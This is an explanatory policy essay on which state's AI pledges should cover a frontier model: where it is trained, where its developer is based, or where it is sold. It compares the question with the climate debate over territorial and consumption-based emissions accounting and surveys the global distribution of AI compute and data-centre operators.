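# Attributing frontier AI development to states: territory, company nationality or deployment market

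## What does it mean to attribute AI development to a state?

Attributing AI development to a state means deciding which state's pledges cover it. The companies that build the most capable models often work in several countries at once, so a government that pledges to limit, test or report on frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) has to know which models count as its own. An attribution rule settles this. It could be based on where the computing happens, which state the company belongs to, or where the model is offered.

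Companies made the early promises, and a company needs no attribution rule for its own models. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as a company document that the British and South Korean governments only announced. Governments have since moved closer to making promises of their own. In July 2026 the United Nations held a meeting that *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, from Brookings, describes as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. On November 30, 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not specify which government would be responsible for which developer.

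### How a frontier model comes about

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, and training is the process that adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, breaks development into stages that different developers sometimes carry out:

- Workers collect, clean and label data.
- In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.
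- Post-training refines the result, for instance by training on a narrower dataset or by rewarding good answers. It takes less computing and more human labor.
- The developer joins the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter for harmful requests.
- Deployment follows. It may be internal, for the developer's own use, or external, through a website or a programming interface. A developer can also publish the parameters for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.
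- After deployment the developer keeps updating the model, often with more training.

The same report finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing during inference, when a finished model is run to answer a request. A pledge that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

The computing power used to develop AI is usually called "compute", and the size of a training run is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of these chips need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP. By the same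 arithmetic, 16,000 chips would need about ten weeks for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice because chips rarely work at full speed. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, so a single model can involve several runs, which need not happen in the same place.

The developer also doesn't need to own the chips. It can rent them from a cloud provider and send code and data over the network (remote access). The provider may be foreign to the country where the data center is located. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogs 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment. The paper presents this as an initial estimate and identifies no operator for about half the projects.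 Still, the building's owner, the data center's operator and the developer renting the chips can come from three different states.

Large computing clusters are harder to spread across countries than the people who use them. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) puts over 90% of the leading firms' projected AI compute capacity in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific. Inference, by contrast, is easy to move. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a parameter that lets Anthropic's customers keep processing in the United States or allow it globally, and OpenAI lets eligible accounts choose a region. A developer could thus use data labeled in one country, pre-train a model in a second, post-train it in a third and serve customers from a fourth.

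### Pledges that states set for themselves

The usual template for promises of this kind is climate policy's pledge-and-review system. Under the *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 treaty within the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), each state writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. It also files an inventory of its emissions, which technical experts review. Every five years, the parties assess their collective progress. A committee promotes compliance, but the treaty requires it to be "non-punitive".

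*Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, in the *Harvard International Review*, compares the Paris Agreement with its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, whose members negotiated binding targets together. Letting states set their own pledges probably drew more of them in, but it also lets them promise little or promise the infeasible, since they have no legal duty to meet their targets. The article presents this approach as somewhat promising for AI, but notes that China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate.

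Suppose a state pledges to test every model above 10^26 FLOP. The compute threshold is exact, but the pledge doesn't specify whose models it covers. It could mean models trained on chips within the state's borders, models its companies train anywhere, or models its citizens can buy. A country full of rented data centers but without developers of its own would have a lot of testing to do under the first reading and none under the second. Reviewers couldn't judge whether the state kept its word, because they couldn't tell from the pledge which models it should have tested.

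Even a carefully drafted treaty can leave attribution unclear. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues obliges each party to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the training cap. It defines twenty terms, including FLOP, training run and H100-equivalent, but not "jurisdiction". The definitions therefore don't settle whether such entities include a foreign company that rents chips in the country or a domestic company's subsidiary abroad.

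The omission causes limited problems in that draft because it seeks worldwide membership and sets one cap for everybody. A run above the cap is illegal whichever party it belongs to, though the parties would still have to settle who reports the smaller runs that need approval. The omission would matter more if states set their own pledges. One state might promise to forbid runs of a given size, its neighbor might promise only to test the resulting models, and a third might promise nothing. The attribution rule would then determine whether any promise applies to a run at all.

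### Counting, regulating and answering for harm

Much of the confusion about attribution comes from treating three questions as one: which state's total an activity counts towards (accounting), which state may regulate it (jurisdiction), and which state is legally answerable if it causes harm (state responsibility). An attribution rule for AI pledges settles only the first.

Richardson and colleagues take several principles of jurisdiction from a standard American restatement of foreign relations law. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and, in their account, conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects on that territory. Lawyers often treat the second case separately, as the effects principle. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both the United States and China have used such extraterritorial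 powers to make their companies hand over data wherever it is stored.

Jurisdiction resembles the three ways of counting AI development, but several states can hold it at once. The state where a data center stands, the operator's state and the users' state can all claim authority over the same facility, and the law doesn't require them to settle on one. Accounting assigns a duty, so it has to specify who carries it. A state may therefore have every right to regulate a training run that counts toward another state's total. Worse for the pledge, a run may count toward the total of a state that cannot control it. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim leads to actual control only with enforcement power, cooperation from the company and suitable international agreements.

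The law of state responsibility also uses the term "attribution", but applies a stricter test: the act must legally be the state's own. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) attributes to a state the acts of its organs, of bodies exercising governmental authority, and of people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. An ordinary company training a model falls into none of these categories. A state could therefore count the training run under its pledge without becoming liable for what the model later does, although it might still be responsible for failing to carry out a binding promise.

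### One company, three states

In a hypothetical case, a company headquartered in state B rents chips in a data center in state A, trains a frontier model there with more than 10^26 FLOP, and then sells access to customers in state C. The development could be attributed to A as the host state, B as the home state or C as the market state.

| Attribution rule | Development counts for | In the example | What that state can act on most directly |
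|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial rule | The state where the computation physically runs | A | The building, the chips and their operator |
| Nationality rule | The state to which the developing company belongs | B | The company, its managers and its records |
| Market rule | Each state whose people or firms are offered the model | C | Sales and access within its borders |

The territorial and nationality rules attribute the training run to A or B from its first day, when that state could still stop it. The market rule attributes nothing to C until the company offers the model to someone there, after training has ended. If the company keeps the model for its own researchers, it may never be attributed to C. This gap is awkward because outsiders already know especially little about internally deployed systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

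The market rule is also the only one of the three that attributes a model to several states by design. If the model gains customers in a fourth country, it counts there too, and nothing changes for A and B. If A, B and C each adopt a different rule, the same model can fall under several pledges or under none.

### Six tests for an attribution rule

The most important requirement is completeness. Every frontier model, including those never released to the public, should fall under some state's pledge, because a system that misses the most dangerous model has failed even if its accounting is otherwise tidy. Any rule's coverage is limited by which states join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a scenario in which the NATO countries and China sign a cap on training compute, while states outside the agreement keep a smaller but real capacity to develop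 frontier AI.

The Paris Agreement calls for both complete accounting and the avoidance of double counting. If one state uses an emission reduction achieved in another toward its own pledge, the host state may not count that reduction too. The AI equivalent would be states A and B both taking credit for canceling the same training run, which would make the restraint look twice as large as it was. Double counting does less harm under a duty to test. If A and B both test the same model, the company bears extra cost and delay, but the second test may catch what the first missed. An attribution rule therefore needs to avoid only unwanted double counting, and which double counting is unwanted depends on what the states have pledged.

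A state has real control over a model attributed to it if it can inspect the development work and stop it when the state's pledge requires that. Without that control, the state has made a promise on behalf of people who don't have to comply. The state hosting the data center might be able to cut off the power without knowing what the tenant is computing. The state where the company is headquartered can demand the training records but may need the host state's help to send an inspector into the building.

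Finke notes that a condition can be unambiguous on paper and still be hard to prove with evidence that every signatory trusts. Finke makes this point about the conditions for loosening a compute cap, but it also applies to attribution. Everyone can agree that a run belongs to the state where the chips are located and still lack proof of which data center performed it.

Resistance to relocation is a rule's ability to prevent leakage, the movement of an activity to a place the pledge does not cover. Each rule gives the company a reason to move whatever attribution depends on, whether computing, headquarters or sales, so resistance depends on how slow and expensive that move is. Finke cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, and twelve months as the fastest plan for one at the gigawatt scale. Renting existing chips in another country would presumably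 be much faster, so construction times alone overstate how well a territorial rule resists relocation.

The last test is fairness, because a rule could pass all the tests above and still be one that states would reasonably refuse. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to equity and to "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which states share the task but do not owe the same effort. For AI, the *Harvard International Review* reports a fear that limits on development could keep poorer countries from catching up with those that already have the infrastructure. In the example, a territorial rule would place the whole burden on A, even if most of the profit went to B and most of the benefit to users in C. Fairness may also affect compliance. Finke argues that an agreement is more likely to be violated if it leaves a signatory too little sovereignty, and a state that carries the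 duties for another country's industry has an obvious reason to violate it.

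## What did the dispute over territorial and consumption-based emissions establish?

Climate policy has faced a similar attribution problem for more than thirty years. When a factory in one country burns coal to make goods for buyers in another, one of the two states has to count the carbon dioxide as its own. UN inventories assign it to the state with the factory. Critics have shown that this makes rich importers look less polluting, but they haven't changed the rule, mainly because a state can measure and regulate emissions on its own territory far more easily than emissions abroad.

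### Two ways to count the same tonne

Production-based accounting, also called territorial accounting, assigns greenhouse gases to the state where they enter the air. National inventories under the UN climate convention follow this method, and national targets build on them. Consumption-based accounting assigns the gases to the state where people finally use the goods or services. Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions* (2026) derives consumption emissions from territorial ones by adjusting for trade:

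*consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions in exports + emissions in imports*

Suppose state P emits 100 million tonnes a year, 30 million of them to make goods for state Q. Q emits 60 million tonnes, including 10 million for goods it sells to P.

| Million tonnes a year | P | Q | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial emissions | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Minus emissions in exports | −30 | −10 | −40 |
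| Plus emissions in imports | +10 | +30 | +40 |
| Consumption emissions | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The world total is the same under both methods, because every tonne subtracted from one country's account is added to the other's. But P looks like a much bigger polluter than the other country under territorial accounting, even though the two are level under consumption accounting.

Suppose Q closes a steelworks that emitted 10 million tonnes a year and buys the same steel from P, whose older mills emit 15 million tonnes to make it. Q's territorial total falls from 60 to 50 million tonnes, even though world emissions rise by 5 million. Its consumption total rises from 80 to 85 million, matching the global increase.

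Consumption accounting has a flaw too, because it doesn't credit a country for cutting emissions from its exports. If P in the table cleaned up its export factories so that they emitted 20 million tonnes instead of 30 million, P's consumption total would stay at 80 million. Q, without doing anything, would see its total fall to 70 million.

In practice the two methods differ by less than this. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, 32% of it from China. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's science agency CSIRO, puts the United States' share at 13% and the European Union's at 6%. All these shares are territorial. *Beyond the Border* (Oger, 2026) compares the two methods for 2023, covering all greenhouse gases and drawing mainly on the Traded Emissions Tracker database.

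| 2023, CO2 equivalent | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial total, billion tonnes (US and China worked out from the percentage gap) | 3.3 | about 5.9 | about 15.5 |
| Consumption total, billion tonnes | 4.0 | 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Consumption compared with territorial | +21% | +17% | −9% |
| Territorial, tonnes per person | 7.4 | 17.5 | 10.9 |
| Consumption, tonnes per person | 9.0 | 20.5 | 10.0 |

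China has the largest total of the three under either method and the EU the smallest, but China's per-person lead over the EU shrinks from 3.5 tonnes to 1 under consumption accounting. Britain's government also publishes a consumption account, and PACT's *Why Do Consumption-Based Emissions Matter?* (2026) accompanies the latest update, which runs to 2023. *Consumption-based carbon accounting* (Afionis, Sakai and colleagues, 2016), a review of the debate, cites earlier research which found that the goods and services British residents used caused about as many emissions abroad as at home.

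### Who causes an emission, and who could have avoided it?

The argument for attributing emissions to producers is that whoever releases a pollutant, and could choose not to, should be responsible for it. The factory burns the fuel and its managers choose the furnace, so the emissions belong to the factory's state. Liu, a critic of consumption accounting whom Afionis and colleagues discuss, adds that both accounting methods aim to change what producers do, and that putting pressure on consumers is an indirect way to do this. A state may as well regulate the producers and let them pass the cost on to consumers.

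Defenders of consumption accounting reply that buyers also cause emissions. Without production there would be no emissions, but as Torpman (2022) points out in *Consumption-Based Emissions Accounting and Historical Emissions*, producers would be unlikely to emit anything if nobody wanted the product. Mittiga (2019), in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, adds that buyers influence how factories make goods, because they mostly choose the cheapest of several identical products, and cheap production is often dirty. A factory that cleaned up alone would lose sales. Mittiga still assigns producers part of the blame, since they can advertise cleaner goods or lobby for rules that also bind their competitors.

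Causation therefore doesn't determine which state the emissions should be attributed to, because both the producer and the buyer can be said to cause them. Control is a better argument for attributing them to the producer's state, since a buyer in state Q can stop buying steel but can't refit a furnace in state P.

Another argument for assigning emissions to consumers appeals to benefit and wealth. The people who enjoy the goods should carry the burden, or the people who can best afford it should, and both principles point towards rich importing countries. Düvel and García-Portela (2026), in *Fairness in Emissions Accounting*, think this gets the order of the argument wrong, because emissions accounts matter for fairness only if duties follow contribution to emissions. If friends splitting a restaurant bill agree that the highest earner pays most, nobody needs to work out who ordered which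 dish. Likewise, if climate duties should follow wealth, governments can look up national income and don't need emissions accounts.

Düvel and García-Portela argue that people are morally responsible for an emission only if they helped cause it, could have known about the harm, and could have avoided it. Emissions from cooking or basic farming are often unavoidable, while those from sports cars and cruises are easy to avoid. People in richer countries tend to know more about climate change and have more luxuries to give up, and consumption accounting assigns those countries more emissions than territorial accounting does. They therefore conclude that consumption accounting tracks moral responsibility better on balance. They call this a moderate defense because the ideal would be to examine each emission separately, which no institution could do.

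One objection to assigning burdens to countries is that poor countries have rich residents and rich countries have poor ones. One reply is that a government can divide its national burden as it likes, for instance by taxing high emitters more. That is true, but nothing requires a government to do so.

The larger weakness is that the whole argument depends on a correlation between consumption emissions and wealth. Among the 25 countries with the highest consumption emissions per person in 2013, Mittiga found only one, Mongolia, outside the World Bank's top income group. But territorial emissions also follow economic size fairly closely. In the same data, which cover 119 countries, GDP accounted for 76% of the variation in total consumption emissions, modestly more than the 67% for total territorial emissions.

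### Moving the factory

The steelworks in the example is a case of leakage. Climate researchers call leakage strong when a climate policy drives the factory out, and weak when the factory moves for any other reason, such as lower wages abroad.

Weak leakage is clearly large. Afionis and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2004 came from making goods for consumers in another country. The evidence for strong leakage is thinner. Some economists found it in basic metals and paper, but others contest it, and Afionis and colleagues call for more data before anyone draws firm conclusions. They add that the emissions in traded goods have many causes besides strict climate rules. Territorial accounts therefore miss a large share of the emissions from what rich countries consume, but nobody has established how much of that production moved because of climate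 policy. The climate record alone can't support a prediction that AI companies would relocate in large numbers to avoid a territorial pledge.

Consumption accounting would remove the incentive to offshore emissions, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce them. Jakob and coauthors, cited in the same review, argue that if Europe taxes the carbon in Chinese imports, China may shift production towards its domestic market, where industries are often more carbon-intensive. Europe's consumption total would fall, but global emissions might not. The EU could even use its dirtiest technology to make exports without affecting its own consumption total.

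Steckel and coauthors, also reported there, found that territorial and consumption-based accounting would be equivalent in efficiency and the distribution of welfare if one emissions cap with tradable permits covered the whole world. Attribution matters so much because existing caps cover only some emissions and states' promises differ.

Düvel and García-Portela assume for simplicity that every state uses the same method. They explain in a note that if one country taxes production and its neighbor taxes consumption, a factory can move from the first to the second and ship its goods back, so that neither tax applies to them.

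A border carbon charge is the main practical answer to leakage. The importing state charges for the emissions from making foreign goods, at the price its own factories pay. If Q priced carbon at $50 a tonne, its steelworks would pay $500 million a year for emitting 10 million tonnes. If the owner moved production to P's dirtier mills, the border charge on 15 million tonnes would be $750 million, so the move would no longer save any carbon costs. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is such a charge on selected industrial goods, and Oger recommends extending it.

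Exporters have reasons to dislike these charges. Afionis and colleagues cite an estimate that the charges could cost China as much as 4% of its GDP, and report fears of "green protectionism". World Trade Organization rules against treating similar foreign and domestic products differently add legal risk. Still, the charges show that a state can influence foreign emissions without counting them as its own, a distinction the accounting dispute tends to blur. The EU uses access to its market to influence foreign factories, while its own binding targets remain territorial. A state could similarly require safety tests before a foreign AI model goes on sale there without counting the model's training as its own.

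### Measuring and governing what happens abroad

A territorial inventory needs mostly domestic data, especially statistics on how much fuel a country burns. A consumption inventory starts from the territorial inventories of many countries and traces goods between them, usually with multiregional input–output analysis. Statisticians link national tables that show what each industry buys from every other industry, at home and abroad. They assign emissions to each industry, then calculate how much of its output reaches final buyers in each country, either directly or as part of other industries' products.

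Territorial accounting assigns the emissions from making each component of a car to the country that made it. Consumption accounting is more laborious because it has to add up those emissions and assign the total to the country where the finished car is bought. This requires input-output tables with matching industry categories, years and currencies, and modelers fill gaps in the tables with assumptions.

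The objection is weaker than it looks, because territorial data are also uncertain. Afionis and colleagues cite a study in which emissions calculated from energy use in China's provinces exceeded the national figure by 1.4 billion tonnes. They also cite a finding that errors in territorial inventories add more uncertainty to consumption accounts than the trade data do. Coverage is no longer a serious problem either, since countries without complete data account for only 3% of global emissions, according to Our World in Data. Delay is harder to fix, and Oger's comparison, published in September 2026, covers emissions only up to 2023.

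Under consumption accounting, a state would answer for foreign power plants and factories that it has no authority to inspect or close, and better statistics wouldn't give it that authority. If the United States had to answer for part of China's emissions, it would want international inspectors to check them. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference, developing countries cited sovereignty in resisting that kind of scrutiny of policies that had no international support. Importing states can influence emissions abroad indirectly, including through border charges, product standards and money for cleaner plants, but all of these depend on how the exporter responds.

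This is probably why even advocates of consumption-based accounting now want it to supplement territorial accounting rather than replace it. Oger wants the EU to formally track its consumption emissions while keeping its territorial targets binding. A decade earlier, Afionis and colleagues similarly argued that governments should report consumption emissions, preferably as a legal requirement, but keep territorial accounting as the official basis.

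### Splitting the account

If producers and consumers both contribute to emissions, they could share responsibility for the total. Some schemes divide emissions along the supply chain according to how much each party gains from them. Researchers who applied this approach to New Zealand assigned 44% of the country's domestic emissions to producers and the rest to consumers at home and abroad. Another proposal adjusts consumption accounts for technology, so that a country whose exports are cleaner than the world average gets a lower total. This corrects the problem in the example, where P cleaned up its factories but Q got the credit.

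The emission responsibility allotment, which economists proposed in 2020, adjusts a country's consumption-based total according to how its trade affects global emissions. The country receives a credit if its trade saved more carbon dioxide globally than the average country's trade, and a penalty if it saved less. It earns credit by exporting what it makes relatively cleanly and importing what its partners make more cleanly. Credits and penalties cancel out across all countries, so the national totals still add up to the world's emissions.

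The economists tested the method on 41 countries and regions for 1995 to 2009, and most results were very close to ordinary consumption totals. The largest penalties in 2009 went to China, at 129 million tonnes, and the United States, at 72 million, in large part because of their trade with each other. The method creates a better incentive than either standard method, because a country can't improve its figure just by moving emissions across a border. But it needs the same trade models, plus an agreed benchmark for what counts as average.

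States would also have to agree on any sharing formula, and each can calculate in advance which one suits it. No physical fact about a factory makes a split of 44 to 56 more correct than one of 50 to 50. Mittiga considers it infeasible, both philosophically and practically, to separate the causal shares of producers and consumers, and therefore chooses between the two simple methods.

### The fuel that no state counts

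Ships and aircraft on international routes burn fuel that fits badly into any national account. A ship may belong to a company in one country, refuel in a second, and carry goods from a third to a fourth, with most of the emissions occurring on the high seas. In 1996 the secretariat of the UN climate convention put eight ways of dealing with such fuel before the convention's scientific advisory body:

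- leave the emissions out of national totals;
- divide them among states in proportion to their other emissions;
- assign them to the state where the supplier sells the fuel;
- assign them to the state of the transport company or operator, or the state that registers the vessel;
- assign them to the state where the ship or aircraft departs or arrives, or split them between the two;
- do the same with the departure point and destination of the passengers or cargo;
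- assign them to the passengers' country of origin or the cargo owner's country;
- assign to each state whatever ships and aircraft emit within its national space.

Several of these options closely resemble the rules now proposed for AI. The place of fuel sale corresponds to the host state, the operator's nationality to the home state, and the cargo's destination to the market state.

Governments never agreed on how to assign emissions from international transport fuel to countries. According to Afionis and colleagues, negotiators dismissed allocation by the destination of cargo and passengers as impractical because they lacked the data. Fuel sales are easy to record, but counting them would assign the emissions of world trade to refueling hubs such as Singapore, and ships can refuel elsewhere. A rule based on where ships are registered has a similar problem, since owners can re-register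 them. A rule based on national space would leave out emissions on the open ocean.

Governments could measure the fuel used in international aviation and shipping reasonably well, but they couldn't agree which country its emissions belonged to, so by default they assigned them to none. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to pursue reductions through the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, and states still report the fuel as a memo item, separate from their national totals. When the EU tried to bring international flights into its own carbon market, major developing countries objected that this ignored their lighter responsibilities under the climate convention. Our World in Data still includes these emissions only in its global figure.

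### Where the comparison with AI fails

Emissions can be divided among individuals. Torpman gives the example of an apartment house built in 1850, whose construction released 2,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases. If it stands for 200 years and houses 100 people at a time, each resident's share is 0.1 tonnes a year. The shares add up to the total damage, so each state can take responsibility for its residents' shares.

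The same division doesn't work for a frontier model. Suppose a company trains one with 10^26 FLOP and sells it equally in ten states. Each state's share of the training is 10^25 FLOP, so if their pledges apply only from 10^26 FLOP upwards, none of them covers the model. The danger doesn't shrink in proportion to the share either, because one capable user in the smallest market might be enough to cause a disaster. Nor can a state usefully test a tenth of a model. A market rule for AI therefore has to attribute the whole model to every state where the company offers it, whereas consumption accounting never attributes the same tonne of carbon to more than one state.

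The ease of copying a model also weakens the claim that demand causes the activity. Making another tonne of steel requires more coal, but serving another customer with a finished model requires only some extra computing and no new training run, because the developer can copy the parameters at almost no cost. Expected sales as a whole help pay for training, but the customers in any one small country could all leave without changing whether the run takes place.

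One state's restraint in AI development also cannot make up for another's excess. With emissions, a cut in one country can offset a rise in another, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. But if state A cancels a training run while state B's developer builds a dangerous model, the canceled run does not make B's model safer. AI attribution is also needed sooner. A climate account that arrives three years late can still guide policy on a problem that builds up over decades, but states that pledge to test models before release need to know whose model it is beforehand.

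Düvel and García-Portela favor consumption-based accounting because rich buyers can know about the harm and avoid it. In AI, the developer usually knows far more about a model's hazards than its customers do, and can decide not to train it. By the same two conditions, responsibility for a training run may fall on the developer rather than its customers, and so perhaps on the developer's home state.

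The climate dispute, however, is of little help on company nationality, because it is mostly about whether to count emissions where goods are produced or where they are consumed. Düvel and García-Portela mention in a note a company with headquarters in the United States, factories in Mexico, Bolivian workers and shareholders all over the world. They observe that production-based accounting leaves it unclear where such a company's emissions belong, but they don't resolve the problem. Some national statistics count residents' emissions even when they occur abroad, but this is not a nationality rule either, because a foreign-owned factory normally counts as a resident of the country where it stands.

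One objection to consumption accounting, that it requires a model of world trade, is much weaker for AI. A rule based on deployment market doesn't need such a model, because a regulator can usually find out directly whether a company offers its AI model in the country. The advantage of territorial accounting is also smaller for AI. Burning a tonne of a given coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide whoever owns the furnace, so fuel statistics are enough for a decent inventory. A data center's electricity use is not a comparable measure of frontier development, since the same chips can train a frontier model one month and serve ordinary customers the next.

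## What would a pledge based on territory cover, and what would it miss?

A pledge based on territory still has to specify what it counts within a state's borders, such as data centers, chips, training runs or the FLOP used in training. These measures give different totals, and the choice between them can change which of two countries ranks higher.

### Four things a state could count

Suppose state A has one data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It mostly serves customers, but over a year developers use it for 20 training runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. State D has eight data centers. One has 50,000 H100-equivalents and hosts a single training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The other seven have 1,000 each and host no training.

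| What the pledge counts | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1 | 8 |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 57,000 |
| Training runs above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 1 |
| Training FLOP | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

Published figures differ in the same way. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* puts 45% of the world's operational data centers in the United States, apparently including ordinary ones without AI chips. The research group Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where AI computing power has gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. A Taiwanese news report on the same estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by 何映辰 (2026), puts China's share at about 18% if chips are counted regardless of speed.

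For a pledge to limit or test frontier models, the best unit is the training run above a set size, because a whole run produces the model to be tested. Adding up FLOP would make A look like the bigger developer, although none of its 20 runs produced a frontier model. Counting chips measures what a country could train, which helps inspectors, but it would also count a data center in A that mainly answers customers' requests. One weakness of counting runs is that a run split between two countries has no single location.

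A state that wanted to list past training runs in its territory would also have trouble finding them. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but assigns each to the country of its developer's main organization. Listing training runs by location would require new reporting, presumably from data center operators.

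### The case for starting with the building

Frontier training needs data centers that draw as much power as a small city, and these are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them with satellite images and permit records. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch did this as an outsider, whereas a host government can also check its own planning files, ask the grid company who uses the electricity, and send someone to visit the site.

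States also have good legal grounds for regulating data centers on their own territory. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and one that small states have as well as large ones. A state can write laws for data centers abroad, but other states may contest them. Territory could therefore give some influence to countries without large AI developers, like those in the United States, or a market that developers can't give up, like the EU's. Norway already requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

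Hosts also control building permits and grid connections, and they use that control. Of the 775 data center projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues cataloged, 12% had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. The two most common causes were political or regulatory trouble in the host country and a shortage of money, energy, skilled people or chips. Dutch projects repeatedly ran into environmental rules. This is good evidence that a host can stop a data center from opening, but much weaker evidence that it can decide what the data center computes once it is running.

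### Where the computing power is

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first map of AI computing in public clouds, the services that rent computing power to any paying customer. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer pages of three large American and three large Chinese providers and listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centers near a named city. For each region they recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent. They also interviewed ten experts, partly because providers keep the number of chips confidential.

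The researchers sorted countries into three groups. The 17 "Compute North" countries had the A100 or the H100, the chips then best suited to training. Only two of them, China and India, were outside the rich world. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only older chips that were more useful for running finished models. The rest, the "Compute Desert", had no public AI cloud from these providers. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, the newest chip, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

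The same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeated the census for their 2025 paper *AI Compute Sovereignty* and added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the paper's counts.

| | October 2023 | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips fit for training | 17 | 24 |
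| Regions with AI chips in the US | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips in the EU | 11 | 27 |

The columns don't show a clean trend, because the EU's jump must come partly from the new European providers. Still, both censuses found training chips in only a small minority of the world's countries. In the update, Brazil was the only South American country with a public AI cloud and South Africa the only African one.

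The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has adopted the method. *The geography of AI compute* treats the 2023 census as a pilot and finds that 13 member countries had public cloud chips suitable for training and another four had chips suitable only for deployment. A later version collects the data automatically from seven providers and divides regions into smaller "availability zones". It sorts chips into four tiers, from those that can train a model to those of no use for AI. Each zone takes the tier of its best chip, so a zone with a handful of A100s ranks the same as one with tens of thousands of newer chips. The OECD acknowledges that the method does not show how many chips are available.

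This limitation is serious for attribution. In 2023 China had more cloud regions with AI chips than the United States, yet Epoch estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. The maps also leave out private clusters and government supercomputers. Meta trained its first two Llama models on private clusters, so a country could be missing from the map and still host a frontier run. The maps are more useful for identifying the fairly short list of states that a territorial agreement would need as members. If every country with training chips joined, the agreement would cover most of the places where a developer could go, even if nearly all of the Compute Desert stayed outside it.

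### Does the host control what runs there?

A state may not control the data centers on its soil, though the case for territory has so far depended on that control. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, and the operator (the company that runs the data center or sells cloud services from it) is often foreign too.

Richardson and colleagues searched for computing projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. They used an AI search tool to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, which they then checked by hand. The projects include data centers, supercomputers and computing clouds, and total $360 billion of investment. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. Because chip numbers are public for few projects, the researchers weighted each project by its reported investment as a stand-in for computing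 capacity.

| Operator | Projects | Investment | Investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, inside or outside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The American share is much larger by investment because American companies run the expensive projects. American companies accounted for all the investment with an American or Chinese operator in 26 countries, and Chinese companies accounted for all of it in eight. The paper puts the foreign-operated share of investment at 53%, but this counts Chinese companies running data centers in China as foreign. Without those, the share is about 49%.

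The weighting is the weakest part of the study, because a dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries and planned projects may never open. The unidentified operators could also raise or lower the result. If they resemble the identified ones, the American share would be about 75%, but they might well be local companies that the press doesn't name. The researchers also warn that public information on China is thin, and the sample ends in 2024, so it misses the building boom since then. The 48% is best read as evidence that foreign operation is common among large data centers, rather than as a precise share.

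Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. They start with an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil, and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. A territorial rule would attribute only the 54% to the United States and the other 22 points to the host states, even though those data centers are also within reach of American law.

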